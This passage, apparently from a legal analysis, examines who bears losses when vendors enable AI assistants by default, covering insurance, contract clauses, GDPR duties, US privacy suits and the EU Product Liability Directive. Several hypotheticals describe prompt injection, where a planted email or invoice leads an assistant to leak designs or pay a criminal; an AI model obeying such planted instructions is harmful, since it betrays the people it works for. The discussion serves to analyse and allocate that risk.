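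In the €3 million example, suppose the firm has a cyber policy with a €2 million limit and pays the first €100,000 itself. The vendor pays €200,000 under the ordinary limit, which leaves €1.6 million in direct costs. The insurer pays €1.5 million of this, far more than the vendor, though the firm has been paying premiums for that cover. The firm bears the remaining €100,000 and, if the policy doesn't cover profit lost because clients left, another €1.2 million.

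AI features that vendors turn on by default can also make an earlier insurance application inaccurate. Insurers ask applicants about their security, and some now ask about AI. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy because its customer had misdescribed its use of multi-factor authentication, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. A firm that truthfully writes "we do not use generative AI" in March may have an assistant on every laptop by August because a vendor added one in an update. Whether the firm must tell the insurer depends on the policy and the applicable law, so it is safer to describe the vendor's update practices in the application.

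### Contract clauses for defaults

Most negotiations concern what happens after a loss. A customer can also try to control the default itself, with wording along these lines:

1. **Notice.** The vendor gives 60 days' notice before it adds an AI feature, lets one read or do more, or sends data to a new model provider.
2. **Off until accepted.** Each such change stays off until an administrator accepts it, and silence does not count as acceptance.
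3. **Preserved refusals.** A refusal continues to apply if the vendor renames the feature, merges it with another or replaces the setting.
4. **Logs.** The customer can export a record of what the feature opened, whom it acted for and what it did.
5. **Exit.** If refusing a change would remove functions that the customer already pays for, it can end the affected subscription and receive a refund for the unused period.

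The wording of the first clause needs the most care. If it covers only new "products", the vendor can extend an existing assistant to the whole mailbox without notice. The clause should also exempt security fixes, since nobody benefits from waiting 60 days for one, but the exemption shouldn't cover an assistant included in the same package.

The second clause would change the first row of the loss table. Under standard terms, a vendor usually breaks no promise by switching on an assistant, so the customer recovers nothing, however high the limit on liability. If the contract says the feature stays off until the customer accepts it, switching it on without that acceptance is a breach, and the customer can claim for the resulting losses. The contract should also state that the higher data-breach limit applies to this breach. Otherwise the vendor may argue that a leak caused by a wrong setting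 falls under the ordinary limit.

The third clause addresses changes like Microsoft's new switch for Claude and GitHub's planned merger of its Copilot policies. Each vendor could say that the setting was new, so the customer's earlier refusal didn't apply. A contract could require the vendor to carry over the more restrictive choice whenever it combines settings. The customer might then lose some features it wanted, but it could turn them back on.

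GSA's clause is a useful model for logs. For systems that act as agents, it requires contractors to provide a summary of intermediate steps, the sources retrieved and any access by human reviewers, as far as the system records them. As Zava suggests, a customer can ask for one of these summaries during a trial and see what is missing. Tom's firm would check whether the log shows that the assistant opened Annex C, because a record of a successful search alone wouldn't show whose salary Tom saw.

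The exit clause should cover data the assistant has created from the firm's files as well as the files themselves. GSA requires contractors to delete embeddings (the lists of numbers that a semantic index uses), indexes, caches and backups at the end of a contract, and to document the deletion. Zava recommends agreeing on the format of the deletion record before signing, which is good advice because a vendor that can't describe the record probably hasn't worked out how to delete everything.

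### Who can get these terms?

The US government has the most obvious power, but even its General Services Administration (GSA) softened its terms. GSA's first draft, in March, allowed only "American AI Systems" and gave the government a licence to use a contractor's system for any lawful government purpose. After industry objected, GSA replaced the ban on other systems with a preference for American ones and narrowed the licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It then dropped the 30-day notice requirement. GSA also capped what a contractor owes towards decommissioning costs after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order, which is at most $50,000 on a $200,000 order.

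Banks and insurers in the EU can cite the law when they negotiate with vendors. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to include certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers, with stronger audit and exit rights for critical functions. The Act doesn't require an assistant to be off by default. But a vendor that already has a special contract for banks will find it easier to add another clause and can't dismiss every request as unusual.

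Smaller organisations do better when they negotiate together. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes, advised its members in December 2024 not to use Microsoft 365 Copilot, after a privacy assessment found four high risks. Microsoft then made changes that a single university probably could not have obtained. By September 2025 SURF no longer rated any of the risks as high, though it still recommended caution.

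Tom's firm is unlikely to get any of the five clauses from Microsoft by itself. Zava recommends that private buyers borrow GSA's structure "without assuming GSA's bargaining power". Suppliers smaller than Microsoft may agree to more than the firm expects. With the largest vendors, the firm's best opportunity is the renewal, when it can ask for a higher limit or move some licences elsewhere. Between renewals, it has to rely on its own settings and its cyber policy. It could also ask its professional body to negotiate for all its members, since thousands of accountancy firms use the same suite to handle clients' tax returns under much the same contract.

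## Who answers to the people whose data the assistant reads?

The clients whose tax returns are in Tom's mailbox have no contract with Microsoft, so a better clause would not directly help them. The same is true of a colleague or a job applicant. In the EU, their main protection is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and gives people rights over data about them regardless of what companies agree between themselves. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed on the changes they want to the GDPR, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The negotiations to turn that position into law were still to come, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the existing duties still apply.

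### Controller and processor

The GDPR assigns responsibility according to who decides why and how to process personal data. That party is the "controller", and a "processor" handles the data on its behalf. Tom's firm keeps personnel files to manage its staff and tax returns to serve its clients, so it is the controller. Microsoft, which stores and searches the files for the firm, is normally the processor.

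Microsoft's data-protection terms of April 2025 follow this division (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft promises to process personal data only on the customer's "documented instructions", which the terms define as the contract, the product documentation, and the customer's "use and configuration of features". But Microsoft writes the documentation and chooses the initial configuration. If nobody at the firm changes a setting, Microsoft can treat its own default as the firm's instruction. And if a client asks Microsoft what Copilot has read about her, Microsoft will refer her to the firm.

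Public bodies have accepted the role of data controller. EFSA (2026), the EU's food safety agency, records that it deployed Copilot by default to all staff, including trainees and outside experts, and names itself as the only controller. *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), the Danish state's assessment of Copilot by Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It, also names the agency using the product as controller. Microsoft's template for public bodies conducting such assessments, *Build Your Own Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025), leaves them responsible for legal compliance.

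It makes sense for the employer to answer to employees, because they know who employs them but may never have heard of the vendor's subprocessors, and because only the employer can tell which files are sensitive. This is harder to defend when the employer can't find out what the product does. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, nevertheless advises that weak bargaining power does not excuse a controller that accepts unlawful terms.

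Even a very large customer can struggle to comply. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which applies a similar regulation to EU institutions, found that the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke the rules, partly because its contract didn't specify clearly enough what data Microsoft would collect and why. The EDPS confirmed in July 2025 that the Commission now complied (EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance with data protection*). The Commission needed more than a year to fix this, so Tom's firm has little hope of doing it alone.

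### Data protection by default

Article 25 requires a controller to process, by default, only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This covers how much data it collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps them and who can access them. The duty binds only controllers. A recital merely encourages software makers to design products that help customers comply.

The customer therefore has to answer for a default that the vendor chose. Under the EDPB's guidelines on Article 25, organisations that use off-the-shelf software should assess it and switch off any function that lacks a legal basis or doesn't fit their purpose. Tom's firm can't defend an unsuitable setting by saying that Microsoft shipped it that way.

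Article 25 doesn't require every assistant to start switched off. If the firm wants to help accountants find their own client work, Copilot may need to search Tom's client folders, but not a forgotten personnel folder. A purpose such as "productivity" would justify searching almost anything, which is why the GDPR requires purposes to be specific. The customer has to define this purpose, unlike the "intended purpose" in the Cyber Resilience Act.

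Regulators punish bad defaults. In November 2022 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €265 million under Article 25 over features that had let outsiders match phone numbers to Facebook profiles on a large scale. Meta was both the product's designer and the controller, so the fine fell on the company that could change the default. In a workplace suite, the designer and the controller are usually different companies.

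### When the vendor adds another company

Under Article 28, a processor needs the controller's authorisation before it brings in a subprocessor. Large cloud vendors usually get a general authorisation in the contract. They must then announce each planned addition early enough for customers to object, and the EDPB accepts that a customer's silence after proper notice can count as approval.

Microsoft used to promise six months' notice of any new subprocessor that would handle customers' files and emails. On 22 May 2026 it cut this to 30 days for subprocessors that support AI, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026). Customers can disable such a subprocessor "until at least 6 months after notice". PPC Land takes this to mean that this right expires after six months. But "at least" sets only a minimum, so Microsoft may let customers disable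 the subprocessor for longer, though it hasn't promised to.

A customer that still objects can end its subscription without penalty if it gives written notice before the notice period ends. PPC Land points out that this could mean giving up email, Teams and file storage to avoid one AI supplier. The ability to disable the supplier is therefore much more useful than the right to leave.

The change also weakened a recent improvement. In November 2025, after three years of talks about seven deficiencies, the data-protection commissioner in the German state of Hesse concluded that organisations could use Microsoft 365 lawfully. One deficiency was poor notice of new subprocessors, which Microsoft addressed partly through the six-month notice period. Thirty days leaves little time for an assessment like the Danish one, which is 245 pages long and whose second version came 12 weeks after the first.

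The date of a customer's last renewal may matter because, under the 2025 terms, the addendum normally stays the same for the length of a subscription. A customer that renewed before the change could argue that it still has six months. Microsoft could reply that the terms let it set new conditions for new features. Microsoft (2026) issued another edition in November, which will govern later renewals.

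Customers also have to receive the notice. Microsoft's guide to AI subprocessors says they can check a list and subscribe to updates. In the EDPB's view, a processor must actively point out each addition, and access to a list isn't enough. An email to subscribers would seem to satisfy this, but a firm where nobody subscribed won't get one.

Only the controller has this right to object. When Microsoft switches Claude on by default, an accountancy firm's client can't veto the use of Anthropic's model to process her tax return. She can complain to the firm, and in some circumstances she has a right to object to the processing itself.

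### Maria's personnel file

Suppose Maria, a colleague of Tom's, took three months' sick leave in 2024. A personnel manager wrote a note about her diagnosis and saved it in a folder that all 400 employees could open. In 2026 an update switches on the assistant without anyone at the firm making a choice about it. Tom asks why a client's accounts were late in 2024, and the assistant's answer mentions Maria's illness.

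The firm had probably broken Article 25 before the update arrived, because almost none of the 400 people needed the note. As with Annex C, the update only made the note easier to find. The firm also needed a reason to process health data that met the GDPR's stricter rules for such data, and explaining to Tom why a set of accounts was late does not meet them.

Article 32 requires both controllers and processors to keep data secure, with measures that suit the risk, the available technology and the cost. The firm will struggle to show that it did so if it never checked its permissions before staff began using the assistant. Microsoft has a better defence, since its software confirmed that Tom had permission to open the file. Arguably, a processor should do more to protect obviously sensitive files. However, Microsoft's terms make the customer "solely responsible" for deciding whether the product's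 security meets its needs, although this clause doesn't reduce Maria's rights.

The incident is probably a personal data breach, because Tom had no work reason to know what was in the note, even though he had permission to open it. The firm would have to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about the breach, unless it is unlikely to put Maria at risk, and would have to tell Maria if the risk to her is high. But the firm will learn about it only if Tom mentions it or someone checks the logs.

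Maria can claim compensation under Article 82 for financial loss and for harm such as distress. She must show a breach of the GDPR, actual damage and a link between them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a breach alone is not enough, but that the damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. It also ruled that the controller must prove its security was appropriate, which helps someone who can't see the firm's systems.

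Maria has a stronger case than a customer whose papers a German electronics shop gave to the wrong person, because Tom read about her illness. The person who received the customer's papers returned them unread, and the Court of Justice held in January 2024 that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse was not damage. The firm also can't avoid liability merely by blaming the personnel manager, since the Court ruled in another case that year that an employee's mistake doesn't automatically excuse the employer.

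She may not receive much compensation. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for people who had only lost control of their Facebook data. More recent German rulings have gone against claimants, according to Baker McKenzie's *EMEA HR Privacy and Workplace AI Newsletter July 2026* (2026). For example, the regional labour court in Hesse rejected a claim over a large cyberattack on employee data because the claimant had proved neither damage nor a violation.

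Compensation for distress over a disclosed diagnosis should exceed €100. But if the folder had contained ordinary notes on all 400 employees, and each won €100, the firm would owe €40,000. That may be less than a thorough review of its permissions would cost. The threat of a fine is a stronger incentive, because fines for breaching Article 25, 28 or 32 can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

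Microsoft would probably owe Maria nothing under the GDPR. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or went against the controller's lawful instructions. A claim that the product was defective would fall under product liability law instead.

This could change if the firm had explicitly turned the assistant off and the update turned it on anyway, because Microsoft would then have gone against an instruction. The same could be true if Microsoft's code bypassed a block that the customer had set, as happened with confidential emails in early 2026. If both companies were responsible for the damage, Maria could recover the full amount from either, without having to work out how much of the harm each caused. The companies would then have to settle their shares between themselves.

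### When the vendor becomes a controller

Under Article 28(10), a processor that decides for itself why and how to use the data becomes a controller for that use. Microsoft accepts this role for some of its own business operations, such as billing and forecasting. Its terms allow it to use the data for these operations only to produce statistics, and only without reading the content of customers' files.

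The Austrian data-protection authority went further in two cases about Microsoft 365 Education, both brought by the privacy group noyb. In the first, a pupil's father asked what data the product had collected about his child. According to CyberInsider's *Austrian DPA finds Microsoft 365 illegally tracked students*, the school, the education ministry and Microsoft referred him to one another, and none could answer. In October 2025 the authority ordered all three to comply with his request. LexisNexis (2025) reports that the authority treated Microsoft as an independent controller, while CyberInsider describes the three as jointly responsible. Microsoft appealed in November, and noyb's *C079-01 Microsoft Corporation* lists the case as pending.

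In the second case, the authority found that Microsoft had unlawfully placed tracking cookies on a pupil's device and gave the company four weeks to stop (noyb, 2026). The school and the ministry said they had not known about the cookies. The authority also rejected Microsoft's argument that its Irish subsidiary was in charge, and found that the American parent company made the relevant decisions.

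Neither case concerned an AI assistant, and most of these details come from the side that won. But they support a broader argument that a customer can't really have decided on processing it didn't know about. Under the EDPB's guidelines, only the controller may make certain choices, including which data to process and who may have access, and a processor must not later change essential elements of the processing without the controller's approval. Extending an assistant from the open document to a whole inbox looks like such a change.

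Microsoft would answer that it told administrators, that the firm agreed to treat the product's configuration as its instructions, and that the assistant still serves the firm's purposes. This reply is strong once the firm knows about the feature and keeps using it, but much weaker for the period between the update and the day somebody at the firm finds out. Treating the vendor as a controller for that period would be sensible, but this is still a legal argument, not an established rule.

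### The Dutch assessments

The most detailed public scrutiny of Microsoft 365 Copilot comes from the Netherlands. SLM Rijk, the team that negotiates with large cloud vendors for the Dutch government, assessed it with SURF, the universities' IT cooperative.

| Date | Remaining risks | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Four high | Not yet possible to use in compliance with the GDPR, though small, controlled pilots could continue |
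| September 2025 | Two medium, nine low | Universities could consider limited use after taking precautions |
| May 2026 | Two medium, according to Microsoft | Unchanged |

SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) attributes the high risks of Microsoft 365 Copilot mainly to Microsoft's lack of openness about the personal data it processed. People couldn't properly exercise their right to see their data, and organisations knew too little about the data Microsoft said it needed to run the service. Organisations also couldn't ensure that Copilot handled personal data accurately. SLM Rijk also began a wider assessment of fundamental rights but stopped because the method didn't suit a general-purpose AI system.

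In the memo, SLM Rijk treated oversharing differently, telling government bodies to manage access rights and sensitive information carefully themselves. Under that approach, Maria's employer is mostly responsible for preventing her problem.

Microsoft then supplied more information and took or promised measures against all four high risks. Privacy Company, the consultancy that carried out SURF's assessment, lowered two of them to medium in its *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025). One was inaccurate or incomplete personal data in Copilot's answers, and the other was Microsoft keeping pseudonymised usage data for 18 months. The remaining risks were low only if institutions took the recommended steps, such as blocking Copilot's access to Bing and monitoring the quality of work produced with the tool.

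Microsoft had also added a "Workplace Harms" filter, meant to stop Copilot from judging employees based on their messages. This could protect someone like Maria from a manager who asks which employees seem unreliable. But a filter can also leave out things that matter, and Privacy Company wanted customers to be able to adjust it or turn it off.

The latest position dates from 27 May 2026. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026), written for Microsoft, reports that SLM and SURF left their recommendation unchanged, with the same two medium risks. Microsoft still keeps the diagnostic data for up to 18 months, and considers both this retention period and Copilot's accuracy compatible with the GDPR. Each organisation must still do its own assessment, and a Dutch university that skips the precautions can't rely on the favourable rating.

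### Thele v. Google

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, so people who object to a default have turned to wiretap and computer-access laws. In *Thele v. Google*, a proposed class action filed in California in 2025, two users alleged that Google had switched on Gemini "smart features", previously opt-in, for all Gmail, Chat and Meet accounts on or around 10 October 2025 (National Law Review). The claims included intrusion on privacy and breaches of the federal Stored Communications Act and California's wiretap and computer-access laws (Holland & Knight, 2026). Google has publicly denied changing anyone's settings.

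Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July 2026 without deciding whether Google had changed the default or needed consent. The plaintiffs had described what Gemini "could have" learned from their messages, but not what it had read or used. Without a concrete harm, they had no standing to sue in federal court. They couldn't seek an order against future harm either, because they could remove the risk by turning the feature off.

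The judge allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint, so the dismissal may not end the case (MLex's *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge* (2026)). It is unclear whether they have done so. Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends technology companies, thinks the decision may become significant as more AI privacy claims reach the courts. The decision's test is hard for ordinary users to meet because they can't easily find out which messages an assistant has read. The vendor is more likely to have records of this, but plaintiffs normally get access to them only after surviving a motion to dismiss.

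Other courts have been more receptive. In August 2025 a judge in the same federal district let claims proceed against the maker of an AI assistant that took pizza orders by phone (Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025)). To decide whether the company was an outsider listening in or just a tool of the restaurant, like an answering machine, the judge asked whether it could use the calls for its own purposes, not whether it had. A vendor may therefore count as an eavesdropper because of what its AI system could do, even though that wasn't enough to show harm in *Thele*.

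In January 2026, however, a federal court in Illinois dismissed a call-centre case. The court distinguished cases in which a company used intercepted conversations for targeted advertising, a separate business aim, from cases in which the interception was part of the service. An assistant that only summarises a user's mail for that user is closer to the second kind. A claim would be stronger if the vendor also used the mail to improve its own products.

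### Can one person consent for everyone else?

Judge Wise's point about turning the feature off applies only to the account holder. Someone who writes to a Gmail user can't change the recipient's settings and may not know that an assistant will read the message.

Under the federal Wiretap Act, one party's consent is usually enough to make intercepting a conversation lawful, so the Gmail user's agreement could defeat a correspondent's claim. Whether that user agreed may still be disputed, because a default the user never noticed is poor evidence of consent. In June 2026 a judge allowed federal wiretap claims over data collection in Google's Chrome browser to go ahead, partly because Google had not yet shown that users consented (Mealey's *Chrome Users Allowed To Pursue Federal Wiretap Act, Privacy Claims Against Google* (2026)).

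California requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation before anyone records it, and people can claim $5,000 for each violation. If Tom's assistant starts to transcribe a video meeting with seven other people in California, his consent doesn't cover them. A clear notice at the start would help, because anyone who objects can say so or leave. Consent is harder to handle for email, since a stored message isn't a live conversation and the sender never gets a notice.

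In the EU, people must consent for themselves, so Tom can't consent for Maria or his clients. Maria's own consent might not count either, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. Most firms would instead rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that allows processing without consent if it is necessary for a genuine aim and the interests of the people whose data is processed don't outweigh that aim.

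According to Baker McKenzie, Germany's Federal Administrative Court has confirmed that a controller can rely on legitimate interests only if it has properly informed people of them. This is difficult when an assistant arrives in an update, because the firm can't tell its clients about a feature it doesn't know it has. If the firm keeps the assistant off until it has updated its privacy notice, a client who doesn't want the assistant to read about her divorce can at least choose to discuss it by phone.

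## When does product liability law make the vendor pay?

Maria might also claim that the assistant was a defective product. Product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for harm even if it took reasonable care and had no contract with the injured person. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The new rules make software vendors much easier to sue, but only for a short list of harms that excludes most of what is likely to go wrong with an assistant at work.

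### Software as a product

Lawyers have long argued over whether software counts as a product under the 1985 rules. Article 4 of the new directive settles this by including software in the definition, and under the recitals it doesn't matter how the software is supplied. An office suite that people use only in a browser is therefore covered, although it would usually be outside the Cyber Resilience Act. An assistant that a vendor adds at no extra charge is also covered by the directive, because software supplied free still counts if the vendor supplies it as part of a business.

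Information does not count as a product, which could make it harder to hold a vendor liable for an assistant that mostly produces text. If Copilot gives Tom the wrong tax deadline, Microsoft could argue that his complaint is about information. But if Copilot deletes his files, his complaint is about what the software did. The same is true of a complaint about a default that gives an assistant too much access.

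The vendor is normally the manufacturer, and a company that puts its own name on a product somebody else built also counts as one. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French trade article, makes this point about companies that sell AI agents under their own brand. When Microsoft builds Claude into Copilot, the model is probably a component within Microsoft's control. If a defect in Claude made Copilot defective, an injured person could claim full compensation from either Microsoft or Anthropic. Microsoft would have less liability if a customer connected Copilot to an outside tool, because merely making a connection technically possible doesn't count as consenting to it.

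### Which countries are ready?

A directive takes effect through national laws, and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to pass them. The law firm Covington reported on its blog, Inside Privacy, on 17 August that only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so. Another eight had published bills: Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. By Covington's count, the other 16 had done neither, although some may have acted since.

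A person in a country that is late in adopting the directive into national law can't normally sue a private company under the directive. The court would have to apply the existing national law, interpreting it as far as possible to fit the directive. The European Commission can take late governments to court, but the process is slow. It begins with a formal letter that gives the government two months to reply, and the Commission sent such letters over several other directives in September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026).

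The national laws will also differ in places. Most of the countries in Covington's survey are keeping a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, but Finland's bill leaves it out. Denmark's bill expressly lets courts order a company to compile new documents from its records, while Finland's limits such orders to how existing evidence is presented.

Read literally, neither the new directive nor the old one covers a product first placed on the market on 9 December, the day Microsoft is due to switch Claude on for EU customers. The new directive applies to products placed on the market "after" that date, and the old one continues to apply to those placed on the market "before" it. A recital suggests that the new rules should cover 9 December itself, and a court would probably agree.

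### Whose losses count?

Only a "natural person", meaning a human being, can suffer damage under the directive. A company can bring a claim that it has taken over from an injured person, as an insurer might after paying one, but it can't claim for its own losses. Article 6 then limits the damage to three kinds:

1. **Injury.** This means death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health.
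2. **Property.** The defective product itself doesn't count, and neither does property used exclusively for professional purposes.
3. **Data.** The product must have destroyed or corrupted the data, and the data must not be used for professional purposes.

People can claim for property they use for both work and personal purposes, but not for data they use for both. If a defective product ruins the laptop that a freelance designer uses for work and for watching films, she can claim for the laptop. If the product wipes a folder of photographs that she uses in her portfolio and the family album, she can't claim for the photographs, because the European Parliament and Council excluded data with any professional use. According to a recital, they wanted to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

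The recitals also state that a data leak is not destruction of data, and that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. Pure economic loss means losing money without any injury to a person or damage to property. But if someone suffers a listed kind of damage, compensation covers all the material losses that result, such as lost income after an injury. National law decides whether it also covers pain and suffering.

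### Is an unsafe default a defect?

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, not what a particular customer hoped for. It looks at the product's design, instructions, and reasonably foreseeable use, the effect of other products, and any ability the product has to learn or gain features after sale.

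Bad design and inadequate warnings are not separate categories, so a default can count under several of these headings at once. A default is part of the design, and leaving it unchanged is a foreseeable use, since vendors know that many customers will never open the settings page. The recitals treat even a user's lack of concentration as foreseeable. A vendor therefore can't easily describe leaving a default unchanged as misuse.

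A warning won't necessarily protect the vendor from liability either, because warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Suppose a vendor ships an agent that can permanently delete files without asking, and mentions this in a notice to administrators. A court would consider the notice, but it would still have to decide whether people are entitled to expect an agent that asks first.

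Vendors have a good argument against liability when the default only lets an assistant read. The test for a defect concerns safety, which in the recitals is linked to people's health and property, and an assistant that finds a document its user may open doesn't obviously endanger either. A safer competitor, or a later update with a narrower default, is not enough by itself to prove a defect. A claimant would have a stronger case if the assistant edits or deletes data, or follows instructions in strangers' emails. Under the recitals, a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective, and a manufacturer remains liable for harm when its product's design allows unexpected behaviour.

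From December 2027 a claimant may also be able to use the Cyber Resilience Act. If a product does not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, the court must presume that it is defective. A breach of the Act's "secure by default" requirement could therefore spare the claimant from having to prove the defect, if the requirement applies and covers the default in question.

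Under Article 13, a third party's act doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person. An attacker is a third party, and a customer usually is too when the injured person is its employee. Suppose a court finds that a defective assistant caused an employee €20,000 in damage, and that the employer's careless settings were 70% to blame. The vendor still owes the employee the full €20,000, but it can then try to recover €14,000 from the employer under national law.

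A vendor can't use its contract, including the liability caps in its standard terms, to limit what it owes an injured person. But the directive doesn't stop the vendor from asking business customers to reimburse it for such claims, although national contract law may. A firm could therefore find that it has agreed to cover the vendor's liability to the firm's own staff.

### When an assistant arrives in an update

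Under ordinary product liability law, a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product was sold. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a connected service or a missing security update within the manufacturer's control. A cloud vendor that can change its product at any time keeps control of it. A vendor isn't liable for an uninstalled fix if the customer received it and failed to install it, which could matter to organisations that run their own copy of ServiceNow.

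These rules help only if the directive covers the product in the first place. An office suite that was on the market before 9 December 2026 stays under the old rules unless a later "substantial modification" makes it a new product. The directive first refers to product safety law for what counts as substantial. If that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

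1. it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee; and
2. it changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

An agent that a vendor adds to an old document suite in 2027 could meet both conditions. The suite used to store and display what people wrote, but the agent can edit or delete it, perhaps on instructions hidden in an email. A 2019 risk assessment is unlikely to have covered that. As under the Cyber Resilience Act, the vendor could avoid this result for its next product by writing a broader assessment, but written proof that it foresaw a hazard could be used against it if the hazard later caused harm.

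Changing the model behind an existing assistant, as Microsoft is doing with Claude, is a weaker case because the assistant does much the same job as before.

A claimant has another argument if the vendor supplies the assistant as a separate app. The app is software, so if it first reaches the market in 2027, the new rules should apply to it however old the host application is. The directive doesn't explain how to treat an assistant built directly into an old program. Courts will have to decide, and until they do, two people with the same loss may have different rights because one of them uses an older suite.

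A substantial modification also restarts the ten-year period after which claims against the manufacturer expire. Within that period, an injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible.

### Proving what the assistant did

The claimant has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Most people couldn't do this if the evidence stayed on the vendor's servers, so the directive lets the court order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets, once the claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible. If the vendor doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product is defective.

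The court must also presume a defect if an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use caused the damage. When a case is too technically complex for the claimant to prove, the claimant only has to show that the product was likely defective or likely caused the damage. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The vendor can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Through disclosure under the directive, the plaintiffs in *Thele v. Google* might have learned which messages Gemini had read. Their claim would still have failed in Europe, because the directive doesn't list reading someone's mail as a kind of damage.

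A vendor may also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not what the vendor's own engineers knew. A vendor will struggle to argue that prompt injection in general was undiscoverable. It might do better with an unusual attack that combines several unknown flaws, unless the country has dropped this defence.

### Photos, trade secrets and a health record

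Suppose the following three incidents happen in 2028. In each case, the vendor first sold the assistant in 2027 in a country that has implemented the directive.

At home, Tom asks an assistant in his personal subscription to remove duplicate photos. It deletes 9,000 family pictures, including the originals. Tom copies 8,000 back from an old phone at no cost, a recovery firm restores another 600 for €700, and the last 400 are lost. The directive covers this kind of damage because the assistant destroyed private data. Deleting originals when asked to remove duplicates also looks like an obvious malfunction.

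Tom should recover the €700. He gets nothing for the 8,000 pictures he restored free of charge. The other 400 probably had no market value, so whether he gets anything for them depends on how national law treats sentimental loss. If Tom had carelessly accepted a clear warning that the originals would be lost, a court could reduce the award, for example to €525 if it found him 25% to blame.

In the second incident, a planted email makes an engineering company's assistant send unpublished designs to an outsider. A competitor copies them, and the company loses €2 million in sales. The company cannot recover this loss under the directive, for four independent reasons: the claimant is a company, the designs are professional data, the assistant leaked them without destroying them, and the loss is purely economic. An engineer working alone under her own name is a natural person, but her claim would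 still fail on the other three grounds. The company has to rely on its contract, its insurance or a claim based on fault.

Maria's case is the closest call. The assistant shows a colleague the note about her diagnosis. If this upsets her but doesn't make her ill, her loss is a privacy infringement, and her claim falls under the GDPR. If it causes a medically recognised depression that could need treatment, she has suffered personal injury and can claim for therapy and lost income under product liability law.

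She must still prove a defect for the vendor to be liable, and that will be hard because the assistant worked as its designers intended when it found a file that 400 people had permission to open. She would have a much better claim if the vendor's code had ignored a block on confidential files, as Copilot's did in early 2026. In that case, the employer's bad permissions wouldn't reduce the vendor's liability.

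| Loss at work | Covered by the directive? | Reason | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes the firm's client files | No | Professional data and a company claimant | Contract, insurance |
| A planted invoice makes the firm pay a criminal | No | Pure economic loss | Contract, insurance |
| An attacker takes trade secrets | No | Leak and economic loss | Contract, insurance, a claim against the thief |
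| A client's tax return leaks | Not by itself | Privacy infringement | GDPR |
| An employee becomes medically ill after a disclosure | Yes, if a defect caused it | Personal injury | GDPR as well |
| An agent wipes private photos from an employee's laptop | Yes, if a defect caused it | Private data | Possibly the employer |

The directive would not cover any of the €3 million leak at Tom's firm, although the leak is typical of the damage an assistant with inherited access can do. ActuIA likewise says that sellers of AI agents will have to pay for harm to people but not for lost money. It notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its agent causes.

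The rationale for these exclusions is that businesses can negotiate, buy insurance and keep backups more easily than consumers. But a small accountancy firm has little more bargaining power with Microsoft than a consumer does, and the directive treats the firm like a multinational.

### The AI Liability Directive that never arrived

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive to help with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what the system did. Companies as well as individuals could have used it, and their claims wouldn't have been limited to injury and damage to property or data.

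The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. It might have helped the engineering company a little. The company would still have had to show fault, and the disclosure rules wouldn't have applied because an ordinary office assistant isn't a high-risk system. Whether the company could recover lost sales would also have depended on national law. French law is fairly open to claims for pure economic loss, while German law mostly excludes them unless a contract or a special duty applies.

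On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over reviving the proposal. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. She wants a new act that also covers testing and development. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, another socialist, talked to Jahangir (2026) about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies involved in an AI system.

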